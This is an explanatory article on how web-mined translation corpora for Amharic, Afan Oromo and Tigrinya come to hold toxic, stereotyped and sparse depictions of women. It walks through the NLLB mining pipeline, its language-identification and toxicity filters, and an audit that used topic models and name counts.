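# Toxic and stereotyped depictions of women in text corpora for low-resourced languages, and why more data does not remove them

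## Low-resourced languages, their text collections and what counts as harm to women

Machine translation, speech recognition, search and chatbots rely on software that learns patterns from large collections of text, called corpora. English corpora run to hundreds of gigabytes. Most other languages have far less text, and developers usually collect it from the web automatically, without anyone reading most of it. Researchers who later examined samples of these corpora found few women named, women tied to a narrow set of roles, and text that insults or sexualises women.

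The main study of the problem is *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages* by Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues (2026), which covers Afan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya, three languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea. They found that harmful depictions of women were most prominent in the language with the most text. This is awkward because the usual remedy for poor language technology is to collect more text.

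### What makes a language low-resourced

A low-resourced language has little digital text, labelled data or software, however many people speak it. (Labelled data is text that people have marked with the right answers, such as comments sorted into insulting and harmless.) This is a working definition, since the field has never agreed on one. For *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), researchers collected 868 papers that use the term or its near-synonym "under-resource" and read 150 of them closely. Those papers' reasons for calling a language low-resourced ranged from poverty and state policy to a shortage of linguists, missing dictionaries, and speakers' lack of say over what anyone builds for them. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%. A lack of text online accounted for only 6.9%, although this shortage matters most for corpora gathered from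 the web. Mbengue, Monnin and colleagues (2026), in *Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?*, still found no clear quantitative definition of the term for knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts such as Wikidata, and proposed a preliminary one.

Researchers class Bengali as low-resourced even though it has almost 300 million speakers. *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2024) attributes a language's status to how much of its text is on the internet, which it says depends on which countries came online first and whose languages colonial governments imposed on whom. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), nearly all African languages remain low-resourced, although Africa has over 600 million internet users. One reason may be the language of the media. In Kenya, for example,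 most digital and electronic media are in English or Kiswahili, whatever people speak at home. Cherokee, with about 2,000 speakers, even ranks higher on a standard scale of digital support than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, which has about 50,000.

The three Ethiopian and Eritrean languages follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. They are among the four most-spoken first languages of Ethiopia, a country of over 120 million people (Nigatu, Canny and Chasins, 2024). Amharic has an estimated 57.5 million speakers, Afan Oromo about 45 million and Tigrinya about 10 million. The largest translation corpus for each holds 16.1 million sentence pairs in Amharic, 3.2 million in Afan Oromo and 1.4 million in Tigrinya. Afan Oromo has the fewest sentence pairs per speaker, roughly half as many as Tigrinya and a quarter as many as Amharic. Politics probably explains part of this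 difference. Haile Selassie's government in effect banned Afan Oromo from schools and administration, and the language's present Latin alphabet, Qubee, became official only in 1991.

*Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) recommends "low-resourced" over "low resource" because "low resource" sounds like a fixed property of a language, whereas "low-resourced" describes a state that outside effort can change, as it did for Arabic. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) objects more bluntly, calling the term an excuse. It argues that where a language has millions of speakers, the material exists and researchers should gather it. That is partly fair, but much depends on how they gather it.

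Nigatu and her co-authors prefer the narrower term "low-web data language", which *Into the Void* (Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues, 2025) uses for a language with limited digitally available data. The term is useful because it specifies what is scarce. A language can have newspapers, novels and a long literary tradition but still have little digital data.

### Where the text comes from

A web-crawled corpus begins with a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many such corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of saved pages. Language identification software then sorts the pages or lines by guessing which language they are in. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) describes two well-known examples. mC4 excludes very short pages and pages containing words from a list of bad words, while OSCAR excludes duplicates but has no further filtering.

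Translation software needs a parallel corpus, in which each sentence comes with its translation. Software builds a mined corpus by finding such pairs in existing text, even if neither sentence was written as a translation of the other. For CCAligned, one of the mined corpora in the same audit, the software first looked for web pages whose addresses were identical except for a language code. It then used a model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning in different languages, and paired the sentences whose lists were most similar. The 16.1 million Amharic pairs come from NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), also a mined corpus, which covers 200 languages.

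Human-translated corpora are far smaller. FLORES contains about 3,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, translated by people into 100 languages at first and later into 200. HornMT has about 2,000 sentences in five languages of the Horn of Africa, and MAFAND has news text in 21 African languages, including Amharic. Older parallel corpora for Ethiopian languages rely heavily on the Bible, the Quran, laws and news, because these already exist in several languages. Human translation prevents mismatched pairs but keeps the subject matter of the source text, so if the English sentences are mostly about men, the Amharic ones will be too.

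The size of a corpus usually determines how it is used. Systems learn from large corpora, called training data, and developers then test them on small, fixed datasets called benchmarks. For Amharic, NLLB is about 8,000 times the size of any of the three benchmarks. Harmful text in training data can shape what a system writes, while in a benchmark it affects what counts as a good score. If a benchmark has hardly any women in it, developers can't use it to find out that a system handles sentences about women badly.

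### Toxic content, stereotypes and absence

People often use "bias" for three problems that have different causes and need different tests.

Toxic content is text that insults, threatens, degrades or sexualises. An invented example is "The woman at the bus office is a lazy fool", which insults one woman but attaches no trait or role to women in general. Published definitions vary. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, define toxic text as "profane, explicit, insulting, or threatening". In practice, they count a document as toxic when an automatic classifier gives it a high score, though they warn that a human reader might disagree. Online abuse of women, also called technology-facilitated gender-based violence (TFGBV), has its own, finer categories.

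A stereotyped depiction ties women to fixed traits or roles. "A good wife has dinner ready before her husband gets home" does so in polite words, so searching for listed insults would not find it.

Under-representation means that women appear less often than men in names, verbs or roles. The sentence "Dawit, the engineer, opened the new bridge on Tuesday" is harmless on its own. The problem appears only across the whole corpus, for example when 95 of every 100 engineers are men, so nobody can find it by judging sentences one at a time.

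A single sentence can have more than one of these problems. "Women drivers are fools", for example, is both insulting and stereotyped. Reducing one problem can also make another worse. Adding ten thousand sentences from pornographic sites would raise the share of women in a corpus, and deleting every sentence that insults a woman would lower it. A single score for "gender bias" could therefore improve while the text got worse.

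Machine translation researchers already separate two of the three harms, under-representation and stereotyping. In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, Vanmassenhove (2024) distinguishes coverage bias, where the data has too few women or misrepresents them, from social bias, where it carries stereotypes. Her example of coverage bias is Europarl, a widely used training corpus of European Parliament proceedings, which has two male speakers for every female one. Ghosh and Chatterjee also treat stereotyping and under-representation as two harms, and show how they can overlap. When a translation system turns a female doctor in a Bengali novel into a man, it removes a woman from the text because of a stereotype about doctors. Neither scheme has a separate category for plain insults, which is one reason to keep toxic content separate.

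### How the three languages mark gender

Counting mentions of women in a text requires knowing where the language shows gender. A genderless language shows it only through separate words such as "mother" and "father". A language with notional gender also has gendered pronouns, like the English "he" and "she". In a language with grammatical gender, every noun has a gender, and other words change form to match it.

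Software can introduce stereotypes when it translates between languages that mark gender differently. Hungarian, for example, has one pronoun for "he" and "she". Vanmassenhove reprints Google Translate outputs in which the Hungarian for "is beautiful" became "She is beautiful" and "is clever" became "He is clever". The person who cooks became "she" and the person who does research became "he", though the Hungarian sentences didn't specify gender. In such cases, the system outputs the most likely translation given its training data, and so reproduces the stereotypes in that data.

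Amharic marks grammatical gender on its verbs. ተማረ (*temare*) means "he learned" and ተማረች (*temarech*) means "she learned". Speakers normally leave out the pronoun, so the verb ending may be the only sign that a sentence is about a woman. A third form, ተማሩ (*temaru*), means "they learned", but it is also the respectful way to say that one man or woman learned. A count of feminine verbs will therefore miss women whom the writer refers to respectfully.

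Tigrinya also has grammatical gender and keeps the distinction in its respectful forms. Speakers use መፂኦም (*metsi'om*, "they came") for a respected man, a group of men or a mixed group, and መፂአን (*metsi'en*) for a respected woman or a group of women. The respectful form therefore shows that a person is a woman, but the masculine form used for a mixed group doesn't show that the group includes women.

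Afan Oromo is harder to classify. Nigatu and colleagues class it as notional because gendered and neutral expressions exist side by side. Where it does mark gender, it uses endings, as in *sooressa* (rich man) and *sooretti* (rich woman). But grammars describe two noun genders, with verbs that agree in the third person singular, which seems closer to the grammatical type. Whichever label is right, counts of gendered forms in Afan Oromo and Amharic are not directly comparable.

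All three languages also use grammatical gender to mark size. In Amharic a big car is masculine and a small car feminine, and in Tigrinya a wide road is masculine and a narrow road feminine. Afan Oromo treats the elephant and the sea as masculine, and the stream and the little finger as feminine. Nigatu and colleagues see a link between this grammar and biased ideas about women, and find another in personal names. The Afan Oromo name *Bulchaa* ("leader") has no female equivalent, although the grammar allows one and *Bulchituu* exists as a title for a woman who leads. The argument about names seems stronger, since using the feminine for a small car doesn't demean anyone. But the size rule does complicate measuring a corpus, because a feminine form may refer to an object rather than a woman.

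Tools made for English handle these features poorly. One simple English method counts "he" and "she" along with words such as "brother" and "sister". A translated version of that word list would miss most Amharic sentences in which only the verb shows gender. A list of insults would also miss cases, because one entry will not match all the forms a word takes when endings are added. Translating the text into English first does not solve the problem, because the translator, human or machine, must turn a respectful *temaru* into "he", "she" or "they", and a machine may choose based on the stereotypes under study.

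### Two meanings of "quality"

Developers often call a corpus high-quality when its text is fluent, in the right language and, for parallel data, correctly translated, but someone worried about harm to women means something else by the term.

The audit by Kreutzer and colleagues assessed correctness and offensive content separately. Volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora and marked every line as correct, mistranslated, in the wrong language or not language at all. They flagged offensive and pornographic text separately, so a line could be both a correct translation and pornographic. Averaged across languages, WikiMatrix, mined from Wikipedia, had the lowest share of correct lines, 24%, and no pornographic ones. OSCAR had the highest share of correct lines, 87%, with about 0.5% pornographic. CCAligned did badly on both measures, with 29% of lines correct and 5.3%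 pornographic. These figures are rough because the samples were tiny and volunteers did not always know the language, but they provide no evidence that a corpus that does well on one measure will do well on the other.

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) also checks a newer web corpus separately for pornography and for text in the wrong language. In most of the 22 languages sampled, 0 to 3% of documents were pornographic, but 31% of the documents labelled Asturian were not in Asturian.

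In English, where wrong-language text is hardly an issue, Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents scored higher on text quality than less toxic ones. Books partly explain this, because they were both the most readable and the most toxic part of the data. A classifier scored quality by how closely a document resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books, so the result is more about which documents such filters score highly than about which ones readers would admire.

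Nigatu and colleagues report a similar split in their three languages. Where there was more data, they found less text in the wrong language or in mixed languages, but more toxic topics. When they read about 300 sentences from the Afan Oromo part of NLLB, 40% were not in Afan Oromo and another 6% mixed languages. Three languages are too few to establish a trend. A larger corpus may well hold more text in the right language, but that does not tell us whether it holds a smaller share of text that demeans women or simply more of it.

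## How demeaning text about women enters a corpus

Developers build a mined corpus such as NLLB in stages, from saving web pages to removing sentence pairs that look faulty. Nearly all of these stages test whether text is usable for translation. Only the last one checks for insults, and it does so to catch bad translations. A fluent sentence that demeans a woman can therefore pass every test if its translation is equally demeaning.

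### What people have already written

Some demeaning text comes from respectable sources, such as school textbooks. Nigatu and colleagues summarise linguists' studies of textbooks in three Ethiopian and Eritrean languages. Barkessa (2020) found that over 63% of the nouns, pronouns and verbs in an Afan Oromo textbook referred to males. The adjectives for females included "poor" and "shameful", while those for males included "resistant" and "knowledgeable". Murra (2023) described women's occupations in Amharic textbooks as "minimum and less respected". Mesele and Asfaw (2019) wrote that femininity is "rendered invisible" in Tigrinya textbooks.

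These books may not be in any corpus, but they suggest that a developer who avoided social media and collected only carefully edited prose would still end up with text that stereotypes women and features fewer women than men.

Translation corpora for the three languages rely even more on scripture. Nigatu and colleagues found 17 papers that contribute translation data in at least one of the languages, and report that over 93% of the datasets contain religious text. That is 15 of 16 if NLLB, whose subject matter they list only as "mixed", is excluded. Three of the datasets contain only biblical text. Scripture is widely translated, and its fixed structure makes it easy to match a sentence with its translation.

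Mining the web did not end this dependence on religious text. Nigatu and colleagues checked how much of the older Amharic-English data also appears in the web-mined NLLB dataset. The overlap was 71% and 74% for two Bible collections and 12% for a third, compared with 3% for a collection of legal texts and under 1% for one of news.

Few people would call scripture toxic. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's paper on building NLLB, even used the Christian Bible as a baseline for comparing toxicity across languages. It measured how often words from its lists of insults and sexual terms appeared in each corpus, then subtracted their rate in the Bible. Scripture probably contributes more to the under-representation of women than to toxicity, because its stories mostly name men.

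Crawlers also miss what nobody has written down. Nigatu and colleagues point to traditions that give women standing, such as Siiqqee, an institution that protects women's rights, and Ashenda, a girls' festival in Tigray. In the Amhara region, the community of Awra Amba lives without gender roles. Several women in the region's history held political office. Written records of these traditions and leaders are scarce, so a larger crawl would not necessarily find many more.

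### From web page to sentence

Meta's NLLB team started with web text from Common Crawl and ParaCrawl, a European project. Together, the two sources supplied 107.9 billion paragraphs across all languages.

Some pages in such crawls are pornographic. *What's in the Box?* (2021) searched a sample of Common Crawl pages for terms taken from adult websites and found at least one term on 2.36% of pages and ten or more on 0.73%. A single match could come from a page about health, so the lower figure probably better indicates how much of the sample was pornography.

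The team worked with plain text files from which software had already removed the page layout. This makes sentences easier to process but loses their context. Once software has split the pages into sentences, an insult posted to humiliate a woman looks the same as that insult quoted in a news report about online abuse, and only the web address can distinguish them.

The team then applied a set of cleaning rules. They discarded sentences that were too short or too long, or that had too much punctuation, too many digits or long runs of one repeated character. When a sentence contained emojis, hashtags or web addresses, they often deleted only these and kept the rest. An abusive post could therefore lose its hashtags and stay in the collection.

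They also deleted duplicate sentences within each language. This probably removes some harmful text, because spam sites repeat the same lines on thousands of pages. It would not remove lines that a site varies slightly, for example by changing the name of a woman or town.

For English and a few other well-resourced languages, the team also scored each sentence with a language model, software that estimates how likely a sequence of words is, and kept roughly the top 30%. They did not do this for smaller languages, because it is hard to train a good language model on little text. As a result, 105.4 billion paragraphs in well-resourced languages yielded 40.1 billion sentences, while 2.4 billion paragraphs in low-resourced languages yielded 3.6 billion.

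Most mined pairs have an English side, so the team expected pairs with good English to have good text in the other language too. That is reasonable for fluency, but it does little to keep out demeaning text, which can also be fluent. In the English data discussed earlier, the highly toxic documents even scored higher on quality than the less toxic ones.

### Guessing the language

Language identification usually relies on n-grams, which are short sequences of characters. The word "essay", for example, contains the three-letter sequences "ess", "ssa" and "say". The software learns from sample texts which sequences are common in each language, then labels new text with the language that fits best. This is fast enough to run on billions of pages.

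Language-identification software does very well in tests but can do much worse on text from the web. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained such software on 1,629 languages. Its median score on text it had not seen was 97.9%, on a measure that combines precision (how much of the text labelled as a language is in that language) with recall (how much of the text in that language the software finds). They then had people check text that such software had picked out of a web crawl, and for many smaller languages only about 5% was in the right language.

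Most of this gap is a matter of arithmetic. Caswell and colleagues imagine a web of 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the language a developer wants. Software with 99% recall finds 9,900 of them. If it also mislabels just 0.01% of the other pages, it adds about 10 million pages in the wrong language. Less than a tenth of a percent of the resulting corpus is then usable. In general:

precision = xr ÷ (xr + (1 − x)f)

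Here x is the share of the web that is in the language, r is the software's recall, and f is the share of other pages that it mislabels as being in the language. When x is tiny, even a very small f can fill the corpus with text in other languages. Developers usually test on samples with similar amounts of text in every language, which hides the problem.

Each language attracts its own kind of mislabelled text. Half of what Caswell and colleagues first collected as Oromo was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times. Letter sequences such as "ess" and "sa" are also among the most common in Oromo. Their Varhadi corpus filled up with badly converted PDFs, and most of their "Chechen" was Russian typed with a space between every letter.

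Software also mislabels text in related languages. Nigerian Pidgin is so close to English that English pages mislabelled as Pidgin outnumber the real ones. Most of the text labelled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the software had learned to recognise those two languages only in Cyrillic. Even a unique script does not always prevent these errors, since people decorate English text with Cherokee letters. Amharic and Tigrinya both use the Ge'ez script, so software seems more likely to confuse them with each other than with English. Afan Oromo uses the Latin alphabet, so its script does not distinguish it from English.

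Caswell and colleagues fixed much of this by filtering with lists of common words and training a more powerful kind of model, which raised median precision from 5.5% to 71.2%.

Meta's NLLB team also took precautions, using software to identify the language of each paragraph and then of each sentence, and dropping any sentence whose language did not match its paragraph's. The software scored about 96% on clean FLORES sentences and 79% on a set of difficult web sentences, where an older tool scored 64%.

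But they also set a lower standard for small languages. For well-resourced languages, they kept a sentence only if the software gave its language label a score of at least 0.9. For most others the minimum was 0.5, and where scores tended to be low, they accepted scores as low as 0.2 to 0.4 to collect a sizeable amount of text. These lower minimums may help explain why 40% of the Afan Oromo sentences that Nigatu and colleagues read were in another language.

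Language identification does not filter out demeaning text, because a demeaning Amharic sentence scores about as well as a polite one with similar spelling. Demeaning text that is mislabelled is also harder to catch, because developers usually search each language with a list of insults in that language. An Afan Oromo list would miss English pornographic spam labelled as Afan Oromo unless the list also included the English words.

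The errors could also remove some abuse. Meta's team notes that software trained on well-written sentences struggles with ungrammatical text, and that odd spellings and mixed languages are widespread online. People often write insults this way, so this stage may remove some abusive posts. Nobody seems to have measured how many.

### Pairing sentences that mean the same

The next stage pairs sentences from separate collections as translations. Meta's team compared sentences in each low-resourced language with 21.5 billion English sentences, regardless of which websites they came from. An Amharic sentence from a blog could therefore be paired with an English sentence from an unrelated shop's website.

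As with CCAligned, a model called an encoder turned each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree. It is 1 when the directions are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

The encoder has to work well for the language in question. The team's older encoder picked the wrong English sentence for 35% of Amharic sentences in FLORES and for 93% of Tigrinya ones. After the team trained a new encoder specifically for these two languages, the error rates fell to 0.1% and 0.89%. FLORES consists of clean sentences with exact translations, so errors on web text are surely more common.

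Cosine similarity alone is a poor guide, because some sentences lie close to a great many others. "Click here to read more" resembles thousands of sentences without being a translation of most of them. The team therefore used a margin score, which compares the similarity of a pair with the similarity of each sentence to its nearest neighbours:

score(x, y) = cos(x, y) ÷ ½[A(x) + A(y)]

In this formula, x and y are the vectors of the two sentences. A(x) is the average cosine similarity between x and the four closest sentences in the other language, and A(y) is the same for y. The team kept pairs that scored at least 1.06, which means the two sentences had to be at least 6% more similar to each other than to their typical near neighbours.

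To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an Amharic sentence means "The woman at the bus office is a lazy fool" and the average similarity to near neighbours is 0.70. If an English sentence with the same insult has a similarity of 0.84 to it, the pair scores 0.84 ÷ 0.70 = 1.20 and goes into the corpus. A milder English sentence, "The woman at the bus office works slowly", might have a similarity of 0.72. That pair would score about 1.03, and the team would discard it.

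The score measures whether two sentences have the same meaning, so an insult and an equally insulting translation score high. Softening the insult in translation lowers the score. This is correct for the score's intended purpose, since a translator who turns "lazy fool" into "works slowly" has changed the meaning. But better matching therefore cannot reduce the amount of demeaning text. If anything, a more accurate encoder should be better at finding the English counterpart of an Amharic insult.

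Machine-translated websites are a likely source of such pairs. Meta's team acknowledges that many sites use machine translation to reach foreign readers and that the mined data probably contains some of their text. A pornographic site that publishes the same descriptions in thirty languages would produce close matches in all of them. It is unknown how much of the Amharic, Afan Oromo or Tigrinya text comes from sites like this.

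In total, the team mined 761 million sentence pairs between English and 148 other languages. Not all of the pairs are real translations. In a sample of pairs with suspected toxic words from several corpora, the team found that a large proportion were mismatched, with toxic words on only one side. Usually the other side left out the offensive part.

### What the toxicity filter removes

The team's toxicity filter targeted those mismatched pairs. A system that learns from pairs that match a harmless English sentence with an obscene Amharic one may later produce obscenities from harmless input. Meta's team calls this "added toxicity".

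The filter uses lists of insults, sexual terms and hate speech that the team had prepared for 200 languages, mostly by translating from English. It counts how many different listed terms appear on each side of a pair. The team proposed removing a pair when the two counts differ by more than one. *Seamless* (2023), a later speech translation project, used the same rule.

The table compares this rule with two stricter ones from *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022). The pairs in it are invented.

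| Amharic-English pair | Remove if counts differ by more than one | Remove if counts differ at all | Remove if either side has a listed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two insults in Amharic, none in English | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| One insult in Amharic, none in English | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Two insults on each side | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| A polite stereotype about wives, with no listed term | Kept | Kept | Kept |

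The filter that Meta's team proposed keeps a sentence pair that insults a woman if the insult appears in both the English and the other language. It also keeps a pair with an insult in only one language, as long as there is only one insult. No version of the rule removes stereotypes expressed in polite language.

The team deliberately kept toxic pairs with matching counts, arguing that a translation system should be faithful to its input even when the input is offensive. If developers removed every toxic pair, the system could not correctly translate offensive words even in harmless uses. This argument is serious because a court interpreter has to translate the threats in a case file, and a woman reporting abuse to the police needs an accurate translation of what someone wrote to her.

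Stricter filtering seems to do little harm to translation quality on the evidence so far. For *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, researchers trained systems for eight language pairs with no toxicity filter and with each of the three rules in the table. Removing every sentence pair with a listed term gave the least toxic output and hardly changed the overall quality of the translations. But a general quality score is a weak test of the team's argument, because it mostly reflects ordinary sentences and is a poor measure of whether a system can still translate a threat.

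Meta's team usually acted only on "added" toxic text, but made an exception for backtranslated data, in which a translation system produces one side of each pair. There, it also acted on toxic text that was not "added". The team's reason was that web-crawled data contains a high proportion of pornographic and toxic content. The mined pairs come from the same crawled text, so this reason seems to apply to them too.

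The word lists also cause errors. For *MADLAD-400* (2023), another large multilingual collection, researchers applied Meta's filter to translation data and checked what it removed. In Chinese and Korean, it caught a lot of pornography. In most other languages, it mainly removed harmless sentences containing words that look the same as a listed term. In Indonesian, Urdu, Tajik, Persian and Norwegian, where some of the data came from the Quran, the lists included words such as "mercy" and "purity". A developer working in those languages could see the filter remove thousands of sentences and wrongly conclude that the data was now cleaner.

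When Meta's team estimated toxicity in its training data, film subtitles and transcripts of educational videos had high rates in several languages, and mined data had a lower one. However, the team counted only pairs in which one side contained terms from a toxicity list and the other had none, so an insult with an equally insulting translation did not count. The lower rate is therefore better evidence that mined sentences match their translations than that they are inoffensive.

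### Whether anyone filtered the released corpus

Meta applied the toxicity filter after mining, when it prepared data to train its own translation system. The corpus that people can download is a version that AllenAI, a non-profit research institute, rebuilt from information Meta released about the mined pairs. AllenAI's *Dataset Card for No Language Left Behind*, published alongside the data, lists filters for language and emojis and, for some well-resourced languages, a language model, but no toxicity filter. The pairs in this public version therefore almost certainly never went through one.

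AllenAI warns that the data may contain toxic content and that some of the translations are machine-generated. It also says that nobody has specifically studied the data's biases, curated the data or labelled it by hand. These warnings are useful to a careful reader, but they do not identify which of the 16.1 million Amharic pairs a developer should leave out.

The public version records where much of its text came from. For sentences taken directly from Common Crawl, it gives the address of the original page, along with the margin score and the language identification scores. Researchers could use these addresses to find out whether the demeaning sentences come mainly from pornographic sites, forums or ordinary news pages. Nigatu and colleagues examined the sentences but did not trace them to their sources. Until someone does, developers will find it hard to know which websites to exclude,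 or how much demeaning text would remain without them.

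## Searching a corpus by topic, name and grammatical gender

Nigatu and colleagues audited their corpora without a toxicity classifier, which is software that labels text as toxic or harmless. Reading everything was not an option either. One person who read a sentence every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need over 15 years to finish the Amharic text in NLLB. The team instead looked for patterns in three ways: they sorted words into topics, counted women's and men's names, and counted feminine and masculine verbs. (They also trained language models on NLLB and tested how the models filled in missing words, but that measures what software learns from the text.)

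They chose NLLB for its size and added three benchmarks. The table gives the number of sentence pairs.

| Corpus | Use | Amharic | Afan Oromo | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | Training | 16.14 million | 3.23 million | 1.39 million |
| FLORES | Benchmark | About 2,000 | About 2,000 | About 2,000 |
| HornMT | Benchmark | About 2,000 | About 2,000 | About 2,000 |
| MAFAND | Benchmark | 1,940 | None | None |

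The team examined only the Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya sentences, not their English counterparts, so the results can't show how often a demeaning sentence has an equally demeaning translation.

### How a topic model groups words

The team found topics with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a method that Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). LDA finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It needs no dictionary or labelled data, which makes it attractive for low-resourced languages.

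LDA assumes a very simple story about how a writer produces a document:

1. The writer picks a mixture of topics, such as 70% family and 30% health.
2. For each word, the writer picks one topic at random, according to that mixture.
3. The writer then picks a word at random from that topic, in which some words are more probable than others.

Nobody writes like this, but the story makes it possible to calculate how probable any text is. The probability that the next word is w is:

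p(w) = θ₁β₁(w) + θ₂β₂(w) + … + θₖβₖ(w)

Here k is the number of topics, θ₁ is the first topic's share of the document, and β₁(w) is the probability of word w within that topic. If "mother" makes up 5% of the family topic and 2% of the health topic, its probability in the document above is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.041, or about 4%. The "Dirichlet" in the name is the probability distribution from which the writer draws the mixture, and "latent" means the topics are hidden.

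In practice only the words are known, so the software has to infer the θ and β values that best explain them. The team used MALLET, which starts by giving every word in the corpus a random topic. It then goes through the words repeatedly, choosing a new topic for each one. It is more likely to choose a topic that is already common in that document, or one that the same word already has elsewhere. Words that often appear in the same sentences, such as "wife", "husband" and "marriage", gradually end up in one topic.

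The result is a list of probable words for each topic and an estimate of how much of each topic every document contains. Blei and colleagues claim only that topics are useful for describing which words go together. The software does not name the topics, so for this audit native speakers read the top words of each one and wrote a short label.

LDA ignores word order, so it treats "The man insulted the woman" and "The woman insulted the man" as the same document. The researcher also has to choose the number of topics in advance. Nigatu and colleagues used 50 for each language's NLLB corpus and five for each benchmark. With 50 topics, the average Amharic topic covers over 300,000 sentences. A slur that appeared in 2,000 sentences would be a serious problem for anyone using the corpus, but it would probably not reach the top of a topic's word list. The word lists can therefore reveal some slurs,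 but they are weak evidence that a corpus has none.

The team treated each sentence as a document. They first removed punctuation, very common words such as "and", and every sentence of ten words or fewer. The length rule probably removed a good deal of abuse, because insults are often short. The invented example from earlier, "The woman at the bus office is a lazy fool", has ten words in English and would have fewer in Amharic, which attaches words such as "the" and "at" to the noun.

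They also removed words of one or two characters. This is harmless in English, but in the Ge'ez script one character usually stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so many ordinary words are short. The filter would drop the Amharic word for "woman", ሴት (*set*), which has two characters, but keep the word for "man", ወንድ (*wend*), which has three. The published Amharic word lists are consistent with this, as they include "man", "women" and "the woman" but never the bare word for "woman". Anyone repeating the audit could easily fix this by setting a different minimum word length for each script.

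The team trained three models for each language: one on the full corpus, one on sentences with feminine keywords such as "she", "her", "sister" and "mother", and one on sentences with masculine keywords such as "he", "his", "brother" and "father".

### What the topics contained

Religion and politics were the biggest subjects in NLLB. Religion accounted for 4 of the 50 topics in Afan Oromo, 6 in Amharic and 10 in Tigrinya, and politics for 11, 4 and 7. One of the three languages also had many topics about refugees and immigration, but the team did not name the language, to protect its speakers. The benchmarks were mostly about news, health and sport, so developers who train on NLLB test their systems on rather different material.

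The most clearly harmful topic in NLLB came from Amharic sentences with masculine keywords. Its top words included a derogatory term for female sex workers, along with "man", "women", "father", "doll" and two words for sex. The speakers labelled the topic "social roles". Because it came from the masculine set, a search limited to sentences with feminine keywords could miss some of the worst text about women.

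In the Amharic sentences with feminine keywords, one topic included "women", "reproductive organ", "sexual intercourse" and "body part", and another included "wife", "husband", "elders" and "her virginity". These topics are weaker evidence of harm. The first also included "problem" and a word that means either "dryness" or "stubbornness", so it could come from medical advice as easily as from pornography. The second could come from a page that demands virginity of brides or from one that criticises the demand.

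The same doubt applies, to a lesser extent, to the topic with the slur. The word "doll" next to words for sex suggests advertisements for sex dolls, which would fit the machine-translated spam that Meta's team suspected in the mined data. This is a guess that only reading the sentences could confirm. LDA makes this fairly easy because it estimates how much of each topic every sentence contains. A speaker of the language could take the 200 sentences with the highest share of this topic and sort them into pornography, abuse, advertising and reporting.

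Many topics about women were benign. One in Tigrinya was about maternity rights, and its top words included "her job", "to give birth" and "for her to take a rest". Another was about women and gender issues generally, and included "girls", "mothers", "institutions" and "violence". The word "violence" may well come from reports on violence against women, so a filter that deleted sentences containing it could remove text written in support of women.

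Some topics contained no rude words but still suggested stereotypes. A Tigrinya topic grouped "woman" and "infertile" with "a child", "who inherits" and "our wealth", as if her main duty were to produce an heir. In Afan Oromo, one topic from feminine keywords had "mother", "house", "to care", "purity" and "to honor". Topics from masculine keywords included one on travel, with "went", "traveled" and "passport", and one on social structures, with "authority" and "foundation". But another Afan Oromo topic from feminine keywords was about personal development, with "learn" and "to grow".

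The search also produced some of this pattern, because sentences containing "mother" and "sister" are often about families. The masculine sentences are a fairer comparison, since the team collected those partly with "father" and "brother". Those sentences also covered family topics, but they included the topics of travel and authority as well.

A topic's label can also mislead. The full Afan Oromo corpus had a legal topic that included *abbaa*, which the team translates as "father". The same list contains *alangaa*, and *abbaa alangaa* is the usual Afan Oromo term for a prosecutor, so the topic is probably about prosecutors more than fathers. It is still relevant to gender because the job title contains a masculine word, but it is not evidence that legal text is about men as parents. LDA ignores word order, so it separates such pairs, and the reader has to notice that they belong together.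 In Amharic, a topic labelled "family" had "xbox" among its top words, which suggests that the topic had picked up text from shopping pages.

Among the benchmarks, MAFAND had the worst topic. Its top words included "hot girls", "university campus" and "for rich people", as well as "monster" and the name of an ethnic group, which the team withheld. They count this as a negative portrayal of women. That seems a reasonable reading of "hot girls", but the list also contains "dam", "inheritance" and "on Facebook". With five topics for 1,940 sentences, each topic averages almost 400 sentences, and this one probably mixes several unrelated news stories. One of them might be an article about rich men who exploit students. A topic model is hardly necessary for a corpus this small, since an Amharic speaker could read all of MAFAND's Amharic in a working day and see how it portrays women.

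### Whose names appear

The team found the names to count using named entity recognition, in which software labels the people, places and dates in a text. They took existing language models for African languages and trained them further on sentences in which people had marked the names. These training sets were small, with 1,205 sentences for Afan Oromo, 1,750 for Amharic and 4,562 for Tigrinya.

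The resulting models were between 94.0% and 95.3% accurate on test sentences from the same datasets. They may be worse at finding names than this suggests. Most words in a sentence are not names, so if the figure counts every word, a model that found no names could still score quite high. Accuracy may also be lower on the Amharic text in NLLB, because the Amharic training sentences come from news, while much of NLLB is religious.

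The models found too many names for people to check, so the team took every name that appeared at least 100 times, 100 random names that appeared roughly 20 to 100 times, and 100 random names that appeared fewer than 20 times. Native speakers then labelled each name as stereotypically female, male or neutral, and as religious, political or ordinary.

Female names made up less than 20% of the names in every corpus, ranging from 7.74% in MAFAND to 18.98% in the Afan Oromo part of NLLB. Among the benchmarks, HornMT had a higher share of female names than FLORES and MAFAND.

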